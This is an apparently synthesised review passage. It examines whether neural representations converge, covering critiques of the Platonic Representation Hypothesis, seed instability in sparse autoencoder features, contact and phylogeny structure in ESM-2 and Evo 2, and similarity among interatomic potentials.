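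The claim about global relations is less secure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, these links made up about 88% of those that the two models' trees shared, so tree overlap mostly repeats the local result. The other links join separate clusters and carry global information. They overlapped more than expected by chance in at least 93% of pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

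Shi and colleagues also question whether calibration removed the global trend. The threshold depends on the highest chance score among all pairs of layers, and a layer whose activations spread over many dimensions can set it even if the two models match best at other layers. As a model family grows, the threshold can therefore rise faster than the score. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, where the score rose faster than the threshold, the correlation fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues compared the models at a fixed depth, halfway through or at the last layer, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families they tested.

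This leaves global convergence possible but not established. Two of the four model families had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before comparing models. With clipping, the correlations between model size and similarity halfway through the BLOOMZ models were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, after subtracting the chance level. Without clipping, they were −1.00 and −0.92, so even the local trend that survived calibration can reverse.

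### Larger samples, newer models and better captions

In a collection of only 1,024 items, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle, and both models will match the photograph to it. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection. With ten nearest neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 for 1,024 items to 0.008 for 15 million. Two models of the same kind still had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so the original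 experiment had measured agreement about broad categories.

Shi and colleagues object that the fall in overlap is at least partly a change of scale, because the tenth neighbour lies closer in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues would probably agree, since they argue that agreement fails at the finer scale. In Shi and colleagues' measurements, the size of the fall depended on which models were compared. Each time they doubled a collection of captioned photographs, overlap fell by about a third between vision and language models, by about 14% between different vision models, and by only about 1% between copies of one language model trained from different random seeds. Overlap due to chance would have halved with each doubling.

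Captions omit much of what a picture shows, which could explain why vision and language models differ in the details. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for standard test photographs. They ranked all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlated the rankings. The correlation between vision and language models was only 51% to 58% of the correlation between different vision models. With CKA, a similarity measure dominated by the strongest directions of variation, the similarity between vision and language models was 83% to 92% of that between vision models. Longer captions increased the similarity only up to 100 to 250 words. The models seem to share a broad layout but organise the details differently.

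The trend with capability also looks weaker in newer language models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia items. When they measured capability by reasoning and knowledge tests, the recent models did not follow the trend seen in older ones. The trend partly continued when they measured capability by two older language benchmarks.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, suspected that the choice of captions affected how strongly alignment correlates with ability. They compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 and correlated neighbour overlap with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. The correlation was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length lowered it only to 0.59,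 so content seems to matter more than length. Overlap also correlated with accuracy on a science test (0.73), but not significantly with scores on a mathematics test. This makes sense if the models share knowledge about the kinds of things that appear in photographs, which helps little with mathematics.

Herbst and colleagues also found that, on the better captions, the overlap between separately trained vision and text models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same kind. CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, scored lower than some separately trained pairs, although its training explicitly pulls each image towards its own caption. Learning to match images to their captions evidently doesn't ensure that images and captions are arranged in the same neighbourhoods. Only about 100 dimensions captured most of the agreement, out of between 1,536 and 5,120 in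 the language models.

### Translating between embedding spaces

If two representations have the same shape, we should be able to fit one onto the other without knowing which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with text embeddings, which are vectors that models compute for whole passages. They call the idea the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis, but it is narrower in one respect than the original Platonic Representation Hypothesis because it covers only models with the same objective and the same kind of data.

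Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, takes a million vectors from each of two models, with the two sets computed from different texts. It is trained to translate in both directions so that a second network can't tell translated vectors from real ones, a vector translated there and back returns to where it started, and translation preserves the similarities between vectors. They then tested whether each translated vector was closest to the target model's vector for the same text, among 8,192 candidates. It was for 82% to 100% of texts, depending on the models, while random guessing would almost never succeed.

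These results are strong evidence of shared geometry, and they go beyond neighbour overlap because the method finds the correspondence by itself. They apply best to texts like the training data, which came from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, translation between the models GTR and E5 found the right text only 1% of the time in the GTR-to-E5 direction, and translation from Granite to GTE found it 8% of the time. GTE and Stella still matched perfectly in both directions, but both models are built on BERT, and their vectors matched perfectly on the original texts even without translation. Their success on medical records is therefore weaker evidence of universality than the same result from less similar models would be.

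Later work simplified the translation. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) used linear maps. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) used only rotations to translate between representations learned from different people's brain scans, again without matched examples. But the people had all looked at natural images, and human brains have much more in common with each other than a vision model has with a language model.

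### Shared settings, shared data and shared errors

Models can agree for reasons other than the structure of the world, such as how they were trained. A network that ends in a linear layer computes the same output if we multiply its representation by an invertible matrix V and the final weights by V⁻¹, so the data can't determine V. Shi and colleagues tested the effect of this on agreement in linear autoencoders, where theory predicts that V depends on the random starting weights. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs met their criteria for agreement at any finite sample size, whether they compared neighbours, distances or CKA. Adding weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, made agreement reliable once there was enough data. Both kinds of run could in principle reconstruct the data equally well, so the agreement came from the penalty rather than from learning more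 about the source of the data.

The training objective also affects the representation. Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, two contrastive objectives produce distances with the same order but different values, which roughly fits the Aristotelian hypothesis. The difference was larger in trained image networks. By the researchers' criterion, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs of runs with different objectives, although the images came from the same source.

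Shared data is another possible cause. Koepke and colleagues write that agreement on broad categories is "expected from overlapping internet data", though they did not test this. The vision models in the 204 pairs were also not fully independent of language. Of the five families, two learned from images with captions, a third learned to assign category names that people had chosen, and only two learned from images without words. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often aim for human-like systems and choose designs that suit the available hardware, which could make models more alike. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the score also depends on the comparison data, and the difference between noisy and detailed captions supports this.

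Models that learn from the same sources can also make the same mistakes. Two networks trained on the skin photographs in which rulers accompanied malignant lesions would probably both place lesions with rulers close together. A language model trained on captions that mentioned the rulers might do the same. The agreement among all three would reflect how doctors take photographs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns more generally that the Platonic hypothesis "risks mistaking spurious correlation for genuine representation".

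Null calibration can't detect such errors, because shuffling the captions breaks every link between images and captions, including those from a shared bias. A high calibrated score therefore rules out chance as the explanation, but not shared bias. Larger samples from the same source don't help either, because they contain the same bias.

A better test would vary how much the models' training sources overlap. A language model trained on English Wikipedia and an image model trained on dated photographs from Europe could both associate snow with December, whereas an image model trained on dated photographs from Australia should associate it with July or August. If the Australian model and the language model still both grouped skiing, snow and cold together, a shared bias about the calendar could not be the reason. None of the studies of vision and language models described here varied this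 overlap, so they can't determine how much of the agreement comes from the world and how much from overlapping sources.

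## Whether sparse autoencoders find features of the model or products of the method

Sparse autoencoders, the tool that Engels and colleagues used to find the circles of days and months, often give different answers when a researcher applies them twice to the same model. Two different models can disagree because they learned different things, but here the model is the same, so the difference must come from the method.

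### Activations as sums of a few directions

Language models seem to distinguish far more concepts than a layer has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, the directions overlap slightly, and only a few concepts are active at a time. An activation vector would then be a sum of a few directions from a much larger set.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover that list from the activations alone. It has a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, usually many times more than the layer has dimensions, and it rewrites an activation x as

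x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset. An encoder with one layer of weights computes the coefficients z from x and sets negative values to zero. Researchers call each direction, together with its coefficient, a feature. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to minimise the average of

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The directions have length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest coefficients.

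### How a circle becomes several features

Suppose the twelve months lie evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on b, with January at (1, 0) and April at (0, 1). Four directions pointing right, up, left and down can reconstruct every month exactly. But February, at (0.87, 0.5), requires two of them, with coefficients that add to 1.37. A single direction pointing at February would reconstruct it with a coefficient of 1. If the dictionary has twelve directions, the loss is therefore lowest with one feature per month, and no single feature represents the circle.

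Now suppose the dictionary has only three directions and TopK allows one at a time. The best solution assigns four neighbouring months to each direction, which reconstructs about 72% of the variance. The groups could start in January, May and September, or one, two or three months later, and all four dictionaries would have exactly the same loss. If two training runs learn groups that start two months apart, each direction in one dictionary has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart in the other. Both runs would find features that correspond to four-month groups, although the circle itself has no such divisions.

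Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways of representing a curve like this. In capture, a small, fixed group of features spans the space that contains the curve. In shattering, different features cover separate stretches of it, like the months above. In dilution, many overlapping features respond and no small group accounts for the whole curve. They trained dictionaries of 512 directions on mixtures of 48 known shapes, such as circles, spheres and spirals. Capture worked best with about four active features per input and got worse with fewer or more.

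They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries 8 or 16 times as wide as the layer (about 33,000 or 66,000 directions). On average, reconstructing a curve took many more features than the curve has dimensions, which puts these dictionaries in the dilution regime. To represent years, most of the dictionaries had some features for the last digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade.

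They also found features for single days of the week, but these may describe the model correctly, since Gupta and colleagues found seven separate weekday states in the same model. Years and temperatures are better tests of whether a dictionary splits a continuous quantity into separate features.

### The same data with a different random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two runs to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the dictionary directions. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions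 typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04.

The two runs shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, with 32,768 features per run, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000. Across nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run. Some of these had clear descriptions, so any single run probably misses interpretable features.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and compared only the dictionary directions. By this looser standard, 52% of features were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns.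 Their automatic descriptions mentioned substrings in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that different runs often choose different axes within the same subspace, as in the example of the months. They tested this on synthetic data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and 20 more confined to a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 did so only about a quarter of the time. The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear because its unstable features effectively fill about 450 to 500 of 768 dimensions, and two subspaces that large overlap heavily by chance.

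Training on more data makes features more stable, up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples of Gemma-2-2B's activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the 500-million-token autoencoder, but only 2% of features matched. With 50 million, 29% matched. They also proved that features converge as data grows, under certain conditions. One condition is that the features are identifiable, and the features in the months example are not. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

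### Random weights and random dictionaries

If a sparse autoencoder finds what a model has learned, it should find much less in an untrained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The autoencoders' dictionaries were 64 times as wide as the layer, or about 262,000 features for the largest. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other examples were the ones that activated the feature.

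For the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while a control network that received fresh noise in place of each word scored near chance. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so a feature can respond to "lion" even if the network was never trained. Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while features in random networks mostly responded to only one or a few. Trained and random networks also differ in stability, since the share of stable features fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues used a random GPT-2.

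In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the model, using Gemma-2-2B and 73,728 directions. In one version, training had to keep each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. Descriptions of these directions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 after ordinary training, and this version did about as well at changing one fact about a city while leaving others alone.

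They conclude that standard tests can't certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. But this version is much less random than it sounds, because a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can turn 37 degrees towards it and reach a cosine of 0.6. Completely fixed directions are a cleaner baseline, and they did clearly worse than ordinary training at reconstruction (0.58 of the variance against 0.85) and at editing facts (0.57 to 0.62 against 0.72 to 0.74). They matched ordinary training at finding a single feature that predicts a given concept, so success at that task is poor evidence that the directions are right.

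### Data with known features

In synthetic data, the true features are known, so researchers can check whether an autoencoder recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder a dictionary of exactly 3,200 directions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK autoencoders recovered 43% of the features and three other types recovered 7% to 9%, although all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the features they recovered were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other types recovered almost none.

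This is a hard test. In the simulations in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), recovering n features with k active at a time required roughly 2k ln(n/k) dimensions. Here that comes to about 200, twice as many as the data had. But TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions could be learned, so the difficulty of the data doesn't fully explain the poor results of the other three.

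Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, used 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, which is comfortable by the same rule. They added correlations and hierarchies, such as a "golden retriever" feature that can be active only when "dog" is. They gave the dictionary room for only 4,096 features because real models probably also have more features than any dictionary. The best autoencoders detected the true features with an F1 score of about 0.88 (1 means no misses and no false alarms), compared with 0.974 for supervised probes. The type of autoencoder that reconstructed its input best was among the poorer detectors.

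Recovery is easier when very few features are active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that full recovery generally fails unless the true features are extremely sparse. The new training algorithm in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions, but with only three active at a time. Autoencoders can fail on these data sets even though the superposition hypothesis is true by construction in all of them, so an autoencoder's failure on a real model doesn't show that the hypothesis is false.

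### New combinations of familiar factors

Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied what happens when known factors occur together for the first time. Suppose a network stores three factors in two dimensions, along directions 120 degrees apart. Each factor has a value between 0 and 1, and at most two are active at once. The training data contain factors 1 and 2 together and factors 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3.

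A linear probe for factor 1 must give it a weight of 1 and factor 2 a weight of 0. Because the three directions add up to zero, factor 3 then gets a weight of −1. If the task is to tell whether factor 1 exceeds 0.5, this weight causes no errors in training, where factor 3 is active only when factor 1 is absent. On the new combination, where both are active, the probe returns z₁ − z₃. With z₁ = 0.9 and z₃ = 0.6, it returns 0.3, which wrongly places factor 1 below 0.5. If both values are uniformly distributed, the probe is wrong 37.5% of the time on the new combination, after perfect accuracy in training.

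Each pair of directions encloses its own third of the plane, so a point's position still determines which two factors are active and how strongly. Recovering the factors takes a nonlinear method and the right directions. In simulations with 50 to 10,000 factors, a solver that was given the true directions and computed the coefficients separately for each input was about 97% accurate on new combinations.

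Sparse autoencoders are nonlinear, but they had no consistent advantage over linear probes. Using a solver to find the coefficients for an autoencoder's dictionary hardly helped, so the main problem was the directions the autoencoder had learned. An older dictionary learning method, which alternates between solving for the coefficients and updating the directions, beat the linear probe on new combinations with up to 500 factors (0.92 against 0.83 accuracy). With 10,000 factors, this method also failed to find the right directions.

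Evidence from language models is limited because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. On ordinary held-out text, with Gemma-2-2B and 16,384 directions, the older method averaged 95.8% over eight classification tasks, a probe on the raw activations 95.6% and the sparse autoencoder 94.6%. These differences are small, and the tasks don't test new combinations.

### Making dictionaries agree

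One reply to the seed results is that the autoencoders need better training. The choice of sparsity method already makes a large difference, as Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2 with 16,384 features:

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty, as in the loss above | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
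| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold per feature) | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The original penalty gives by far the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. Other methods restrict the dictionary. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, and *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each feature's encoder weights to its dictionary direction.

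In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights. On Pythia-70M, this raised the share of features common to different seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left only about 1,700 of the dictionary's 16,384 features active, so the number of shared features rose less steeply, from at most 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller dictionary.

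Agreement is weaker evidence about the model when it results from a restriction. Weight decay alone could similarly make Shi and colleagues' linear autoencoders agree. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided part of this problem by pooling features from several ordinary runs and keeping those that recurred most often. After brief further training, the dictionary built from these features reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard one.

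Another reply is that there need not be one correct dictionary. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Bhalla and colleagues argue that different ways of dividing up a curve can be equally valid. The months example supports this view, since all four groupings describe the circle equally well. But accepting it means giving up the hope, which Paulo and Belrose quote from earlier work, of listing every feature in a model and so checking that the model "will never lie". It is also a reason to study groups of features. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by whether they tend to activate together or exclude each other, and recovered known structures such as temperature and colour. They describe this as a workaround, because many features respond to several things at once.

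### What a found feature is evidence for

A feature with a convincing description shows that the activations contain information about some pattern in the text. As the random networks demonstrate, the model may have passed that pattern on from the text without learning it. The evidence that the model learned the feature is much stronger if the feature recurs across seeds without a constraint that forces it to, and disappears when the model's weights are random.

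Even then, the feature may reflect a quirk of the training data, like the rulers in the skin photographs, and later layers may not use it.

For a curved structure, the boundaries of a single feature mean little. A feature that responds from March to June is good evidence that the model distinguishes months, but another run of the autoencoder may place a boundary in May.

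## Protein and genome models checked against laboratory and evolutionary data

Protein models can be checked against laboratory measurements, a kind of check that photographs and ordinary text do not offer. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, and a network can learn from millions of these strings by filling in hidden letters. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that laboratories can measure, for example by X-ray crystallography. If a network trained only on strings encodes this shape, it can't have copied the shape from the measurements.

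Even when a model matches laboratory or evolutionary data, the structure it has learned could come from the physics of folding, from the shared ancestry of the species in the database, or from biologists' choice of which species to sequence.

### Contacts and coevolution

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. Two residues form a residue contact if they touch when the chain folds, even if they are far apart along it. For example, a positively charged residue at position 30 might touch a negatively charged one at position 80. A mutation that makes position 30 negative removes the attraction, and a second mutation that makes position 80 positive restores it. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which biologists call coevolution.

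Long before language models, researchers aligned related sequences to search for such pairs. But raw correlations can also link positions that don't touch. If position 1 touches position 2 and position 2 touches position 3, each with a correlation of 0.8, positions 1 and 3 can have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 without touching. Inverting the table of correlations removes this indirect link by making the entry for positions 1 and 3 zero. According to the review *Foundation models in molecular biology*, deriving contacts from many sequences and then predicting the structure from those contacts became the dominant approach.

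Shared ancestry also produces correlations between positions. If 500 related species inherited one pair of amino acids and another 500 inherited a different pair, the 1,000 sequences show a perfect correlation that may reflect a single ancient split. Arcadia Science (2025) describes a data set whose apparent statistical power differs by two orders of magnitude depending on whether the analyst treats the samples as independent. A standard correction removes some of this background by subtracting from each pair's score the value predicted from the average scores of its two positions.

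A protein language model receives one sequence at a time, with no related sequences to compare. In 2021, Rao and colleagues studied such a model that had learned only to fill in hidden amino acids. They found that contacts were still visible in its attention maps, which record how strongly each position draws on every other. A small regression model, fitted to a few known structures, could turn these maps into contact predictions.

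### Physics or stored statistics

Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, asked how the widely used model ESM-2 does this. They considered whether it had learned the physics of folding, stored coevolution statistics for each whole protein family, or stored them for short stretches of sequence (motifs) that interact.

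Earlier work had found that ESM-2 does better on proteins with many similar sequences in its training data. A complete physical model would not depend on such similar sequences, so ESM-2 has not learned one. It could still have learned part of the physics, because a network that had done so might also do better on familiar proteins.

A more direct test used 18 isoforms, variants of a protein that arise when a cell leaves out part of the gene's RNA copy. One variant of myoglobin lacks two of the protein's helices, which would expose water-repelling residues that normally lie inside, so the variant probably doesn't keep myoglobin's usual shape. ESMFold, which adds a structure-predicting network to ESM-2, still predicted that shape for the rest of the chain, to within 0.81 ångströms (an atom is one to a few ångströms across). The other isoforms gave similar results.

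In these cases, the model predicts structures based on resemblance to known proteins, and those structures are probably wrong. But nobody has measured the isoforms' real shapes, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. AlphaFold2, which does compare related sequences, made the same error. The structure-predicting part of ESMFold was also trained on known structures, mostly from proteins that fold well, so some of the error may come from that training data and not from ESM-2.

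One test of ESM-2 alone changed each position of a protein to each of the 20 amino acids and recorded how the model's predictions changed at every other position. For a protein of length L, this gives an L × 20 × L × 20 table called the categorical Jacobian. Collapsing each 20 × 20 block to one number gives a contact map without any training on structures.

The test used the L/2 most confident contact predictions for positions more than 24 residues apart, where L is the protein's length. Averaged over 1,431 proteins, 80% of ESM-2's predictions were real contacts, compared with 67% for a linear coevolution model fitted separately to each family. A contact predictor trained on known structures reached 87%. ESM-2's advantage over the linear model is not by itself evidence that it learned physics, because it can pool statistics from motifs that recur in different families. The test set also contained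 only families with more than 1,000 known sequences, so the scores don't apply to proteins with few relatives.

The masking experiment tested whether ESM-2 relies on recognising whole protein families or local motifs. The researchers hid an entire protein except for two segments of 11 residues that touch in the folded structure, then revealed more of it. Revealing the residues next to the segments was about three times as effective as revealing random ones when the segments were close together in the sequence, and about 2.5 times as effective when they were far apart. If ESM-2 had to recognise the family first, residues from anywhere in the protein should have helped about equally. For segments close together in the sequence, revealing about 16 residues on each side recovered half of the contacts.

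Recovery was often abrupt. In one starch-binding protein, the predicted contact between two helices was absent with 13 extra residues on each side and complete with 14. Such a sudden switch looks more like recognising a stored pattern than calculating forces. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 mostly looks up pairs of motifs, but they don't rule out that the model also stores whole folds. It sometimes predicted contacts in parts of the protein that were still hidden, which suggests that some stored patterns are larger than a pair of short segments.

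A rough calculation shows that the storage is feasible. A protein of 256 residues has 32,640 pairs of positions, and each pair needs 20 × 20 numbers, one for each combination of amino acids, so 20,000 families would need 261 billion. Keeping only pairs in contact, where each position touches about four others, reduces this to 4 billion. That is close to the size at which ESM-2's improvement tapers off, about 3 billion parameters. The similarity is suggestive, but a network needn't use one parameter to store each number.

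Contacts between amino acids in a protein are physical, but ESM-2 seems to predict them mainly from patterns left by evolution. Selection kept the pairs of amino acids that hold proteins together, and the model learned which pairs survived. How well it learned them depends on how many relatives of each protein biologists have sequenced.

The later paper *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* makes the same distinction for ancestry, separating modelling which amino acids are likely at a position from inferring the relationships that produced a set of sequences. In *The Geometric Alignment Tax*, Raju (2026) tested whether the distances between ESM-2's representations of proteins survive small changes to the sequences. With 1% of residues changed, a composite stability score fell from 0.463 for the smallest model to 0.391 for the one with 3 billion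 parameters, then rose to 0.445 for the largest. Raju interprets the fall as a loss of geometric accuracy and attributes the later rise to the representations all shifting together. But a single mutation can stop a real protein from working, so a more sensitive representation isn't necessarily a worse one. Testing whether it is worse would require comparing the shifts with the measured effects of mutations.

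### The tree of life in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a DNA language model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). In 2025, Pearce and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, looked for evolutionary relationships in Evo 2's activations. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* summarises the result as "the entire tree of life lies on a complex manifold". This summary is too broad because the study used only bacteria.

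*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes the method and an attempt to repeat it. The researchers took activations from layer 24 for stretches of DNA covering about 5% of each genome and averaged them into one vector per species. They then compared the distances between more than 2,400 species with the branch lengths separating them on a reference tree, in three ways:

| Distance between species in Evo 2 | Correlation with the tree, Goodfire | Correlation with the tree, repeat |
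|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance between the two vectors | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Shortest path through neighbouring species | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle after a trained projection to ten dimensions | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The first row gives rank correlations. The projection in the last row is a linear map trained on distances from the tree, so it works like a probe. Each species has 4,096 activations, more than there are species, and a linear map with that many inputs can fit almost any arrangement of the species it was trained on. Goodfire's most important control was therefore to withhold about 20% of the species, in whole branches of the tree, and it still reported 0.98.

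The repeat had no such control and scored the projection on the same species used to fit it. That should have raised the correlation, so the difference in scoring can't explain why it was so much lower. The researchers who ran the repeat suspect that the cause was their choice of species, which came from three files of Evo 2's training data and covered the tree unevenly. The correlation also depends partly on how researchers sample the database, because a sample with many close relatives and many distant ones gives a higher correlation than one in which most pairs are about equally distant, even if the model is the same.

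The reference tree is also less independent than a crystal structure, because the Genome Taxonomy Database calculates it from the sequences of 120 genes that most bacteria share. Evo 2 may even have learned some taxonomy directly from labels, since a later stage of its training used DNA with taxonomic labels, such as the domain and phylum, inserted every 131,000 bases. The repeat analysis left these labels out of the test sequences, but the model would still retain anything it had already learned from them.

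### How much letter counts explain

Even without labels, a model could reproduce the tree by recording how often each genome uses certain letters and combinations. Species inherit these habits from their ancestors, and the habits drift over time. Suppose d of them drift independently at random, each with variance σ² per unit of branch length. For two species separated by a total branch length T, the average squared difference is then

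squared distance = d σ² T

with a typical relative error of √(2/d), or about 14% for 100 habits. Distances between lists of letter counts would therefore track the tree closely, much as word co-occurrence puts the months in order. Averaging over many stretches of DNA doesn't remove such genome-wide habits, and neither does withholding whole branches, because the withheld species inherited theirs in the same way.

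Two studies of Evo 2 suggest that this explanation is worth taking seriously, although neither measured evolutionary distances. *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition* (Civale, Bagdanov and Magi, 2026) compared DNA models with simple counts of all 4,096 six-letter combinations. The counts beat the representations of a smaller version of Evo 2, with about a billion parameters, on 52 of 57 classification tasks. Adding those representations to the counts improved results on only eight tasks.

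Raju compared Evo 2's representations of DNA sequences with its representations of their opposite strands, which carry the same information in different letters when read backwards. On human DNA, the distances between the representations of the original sequences had a rank correlation of 0.879 with the corresponding distances for the opposite strands, compared with 0.139 on random DNA. Real sequences shuffled to preserve each one's counts of letter pairs closed 97% of the gap between random and human DNA, while artificial DNA that matched only the average counts of the whole sample closed 3%.

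Raju concludes that Evo 2's representations work like a table of letter-combination counts for each sequence. The experiment shows that such counts can account for Evo 2's agreement between strands, but the representations may also contain other information. Civale and colleagues found that a linear map from six-letter counts explained only about 17% of the variance in the smaller model's representations. The rest could be information about order, a nonlinear function of the counts, or noise.

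DNA models can learn more than composition. Adding representations from another model, NTv3, to the six-letter counts improved performance on 46 of the 57 tasks. When Civale and colleagues shuffled the DNA without changing any of these counts, NTv3's average score fell by 0.079, on a scale where 1 is perfect, even after they retrained the classifier.

For the tree, the natural baseline is to train Goodfire's ten-dimensional projection on six-letter counts from the same species and withhold the same branches. A score close to 0.98 would still mean that the geometry reflects evolutionary history, since the counts are inherited, but it would give no reason to think that Evo 2 infers ancestry. The same doubt applies to agreement between genome models. *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome* (Wu, 2026) reports a strong linear correspondence between Evo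 2 and the separately trained GenomeOcean, but this could arise because both models track sequence composition.

### Models of molecules and materials

Interatomic potentials are networks that predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Most learn from density functional theory, an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation, so two potentials can make similar predictions because both have learned its errors.

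Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. They measured similarity mainly with a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items that are close neighbours in both models. On materials from the OMat24 collection, models with smaller energy errors were more similar to the best model, UMA Medium. The researchers take this as evidence of "a common underlying representation of physical reality".

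Shared training data could explain much of the trend. UMA Medium was trained partly on OMat24, and other models trained on that dataset should both make smaller errors on its materials and resemble UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues found that potentials with different designs but the same training data were more alike than potentials with the same design but different data. The trend also appears within families of models trained on the same data, which is better evidence, but Shi and colleagues note that nobody has checked whether it holds after calibration against chance. They also point out that Edamadaka and colleagues found strong similarity between one group of Orb potentials and the MACE potentials, which directly conflicts with Li and Walsh's finding of almost no overlap between the neighbours in Orb and MACE models.

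Composition is a concern here too, because Edamadaka and colleagues averaged each model's vectors over all the atoms in a structure. If an atom's vector depends mostly on its element, the average contains little more information than the chemical formula. They subtracted the effect of composition from the energies when measuring errors, but not from the representations when comparing models. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026), which compares Orb with UMA, distinguishes learned convergence from agreement that only reflects the periodic table, since both models receive the atomic numbers as input.

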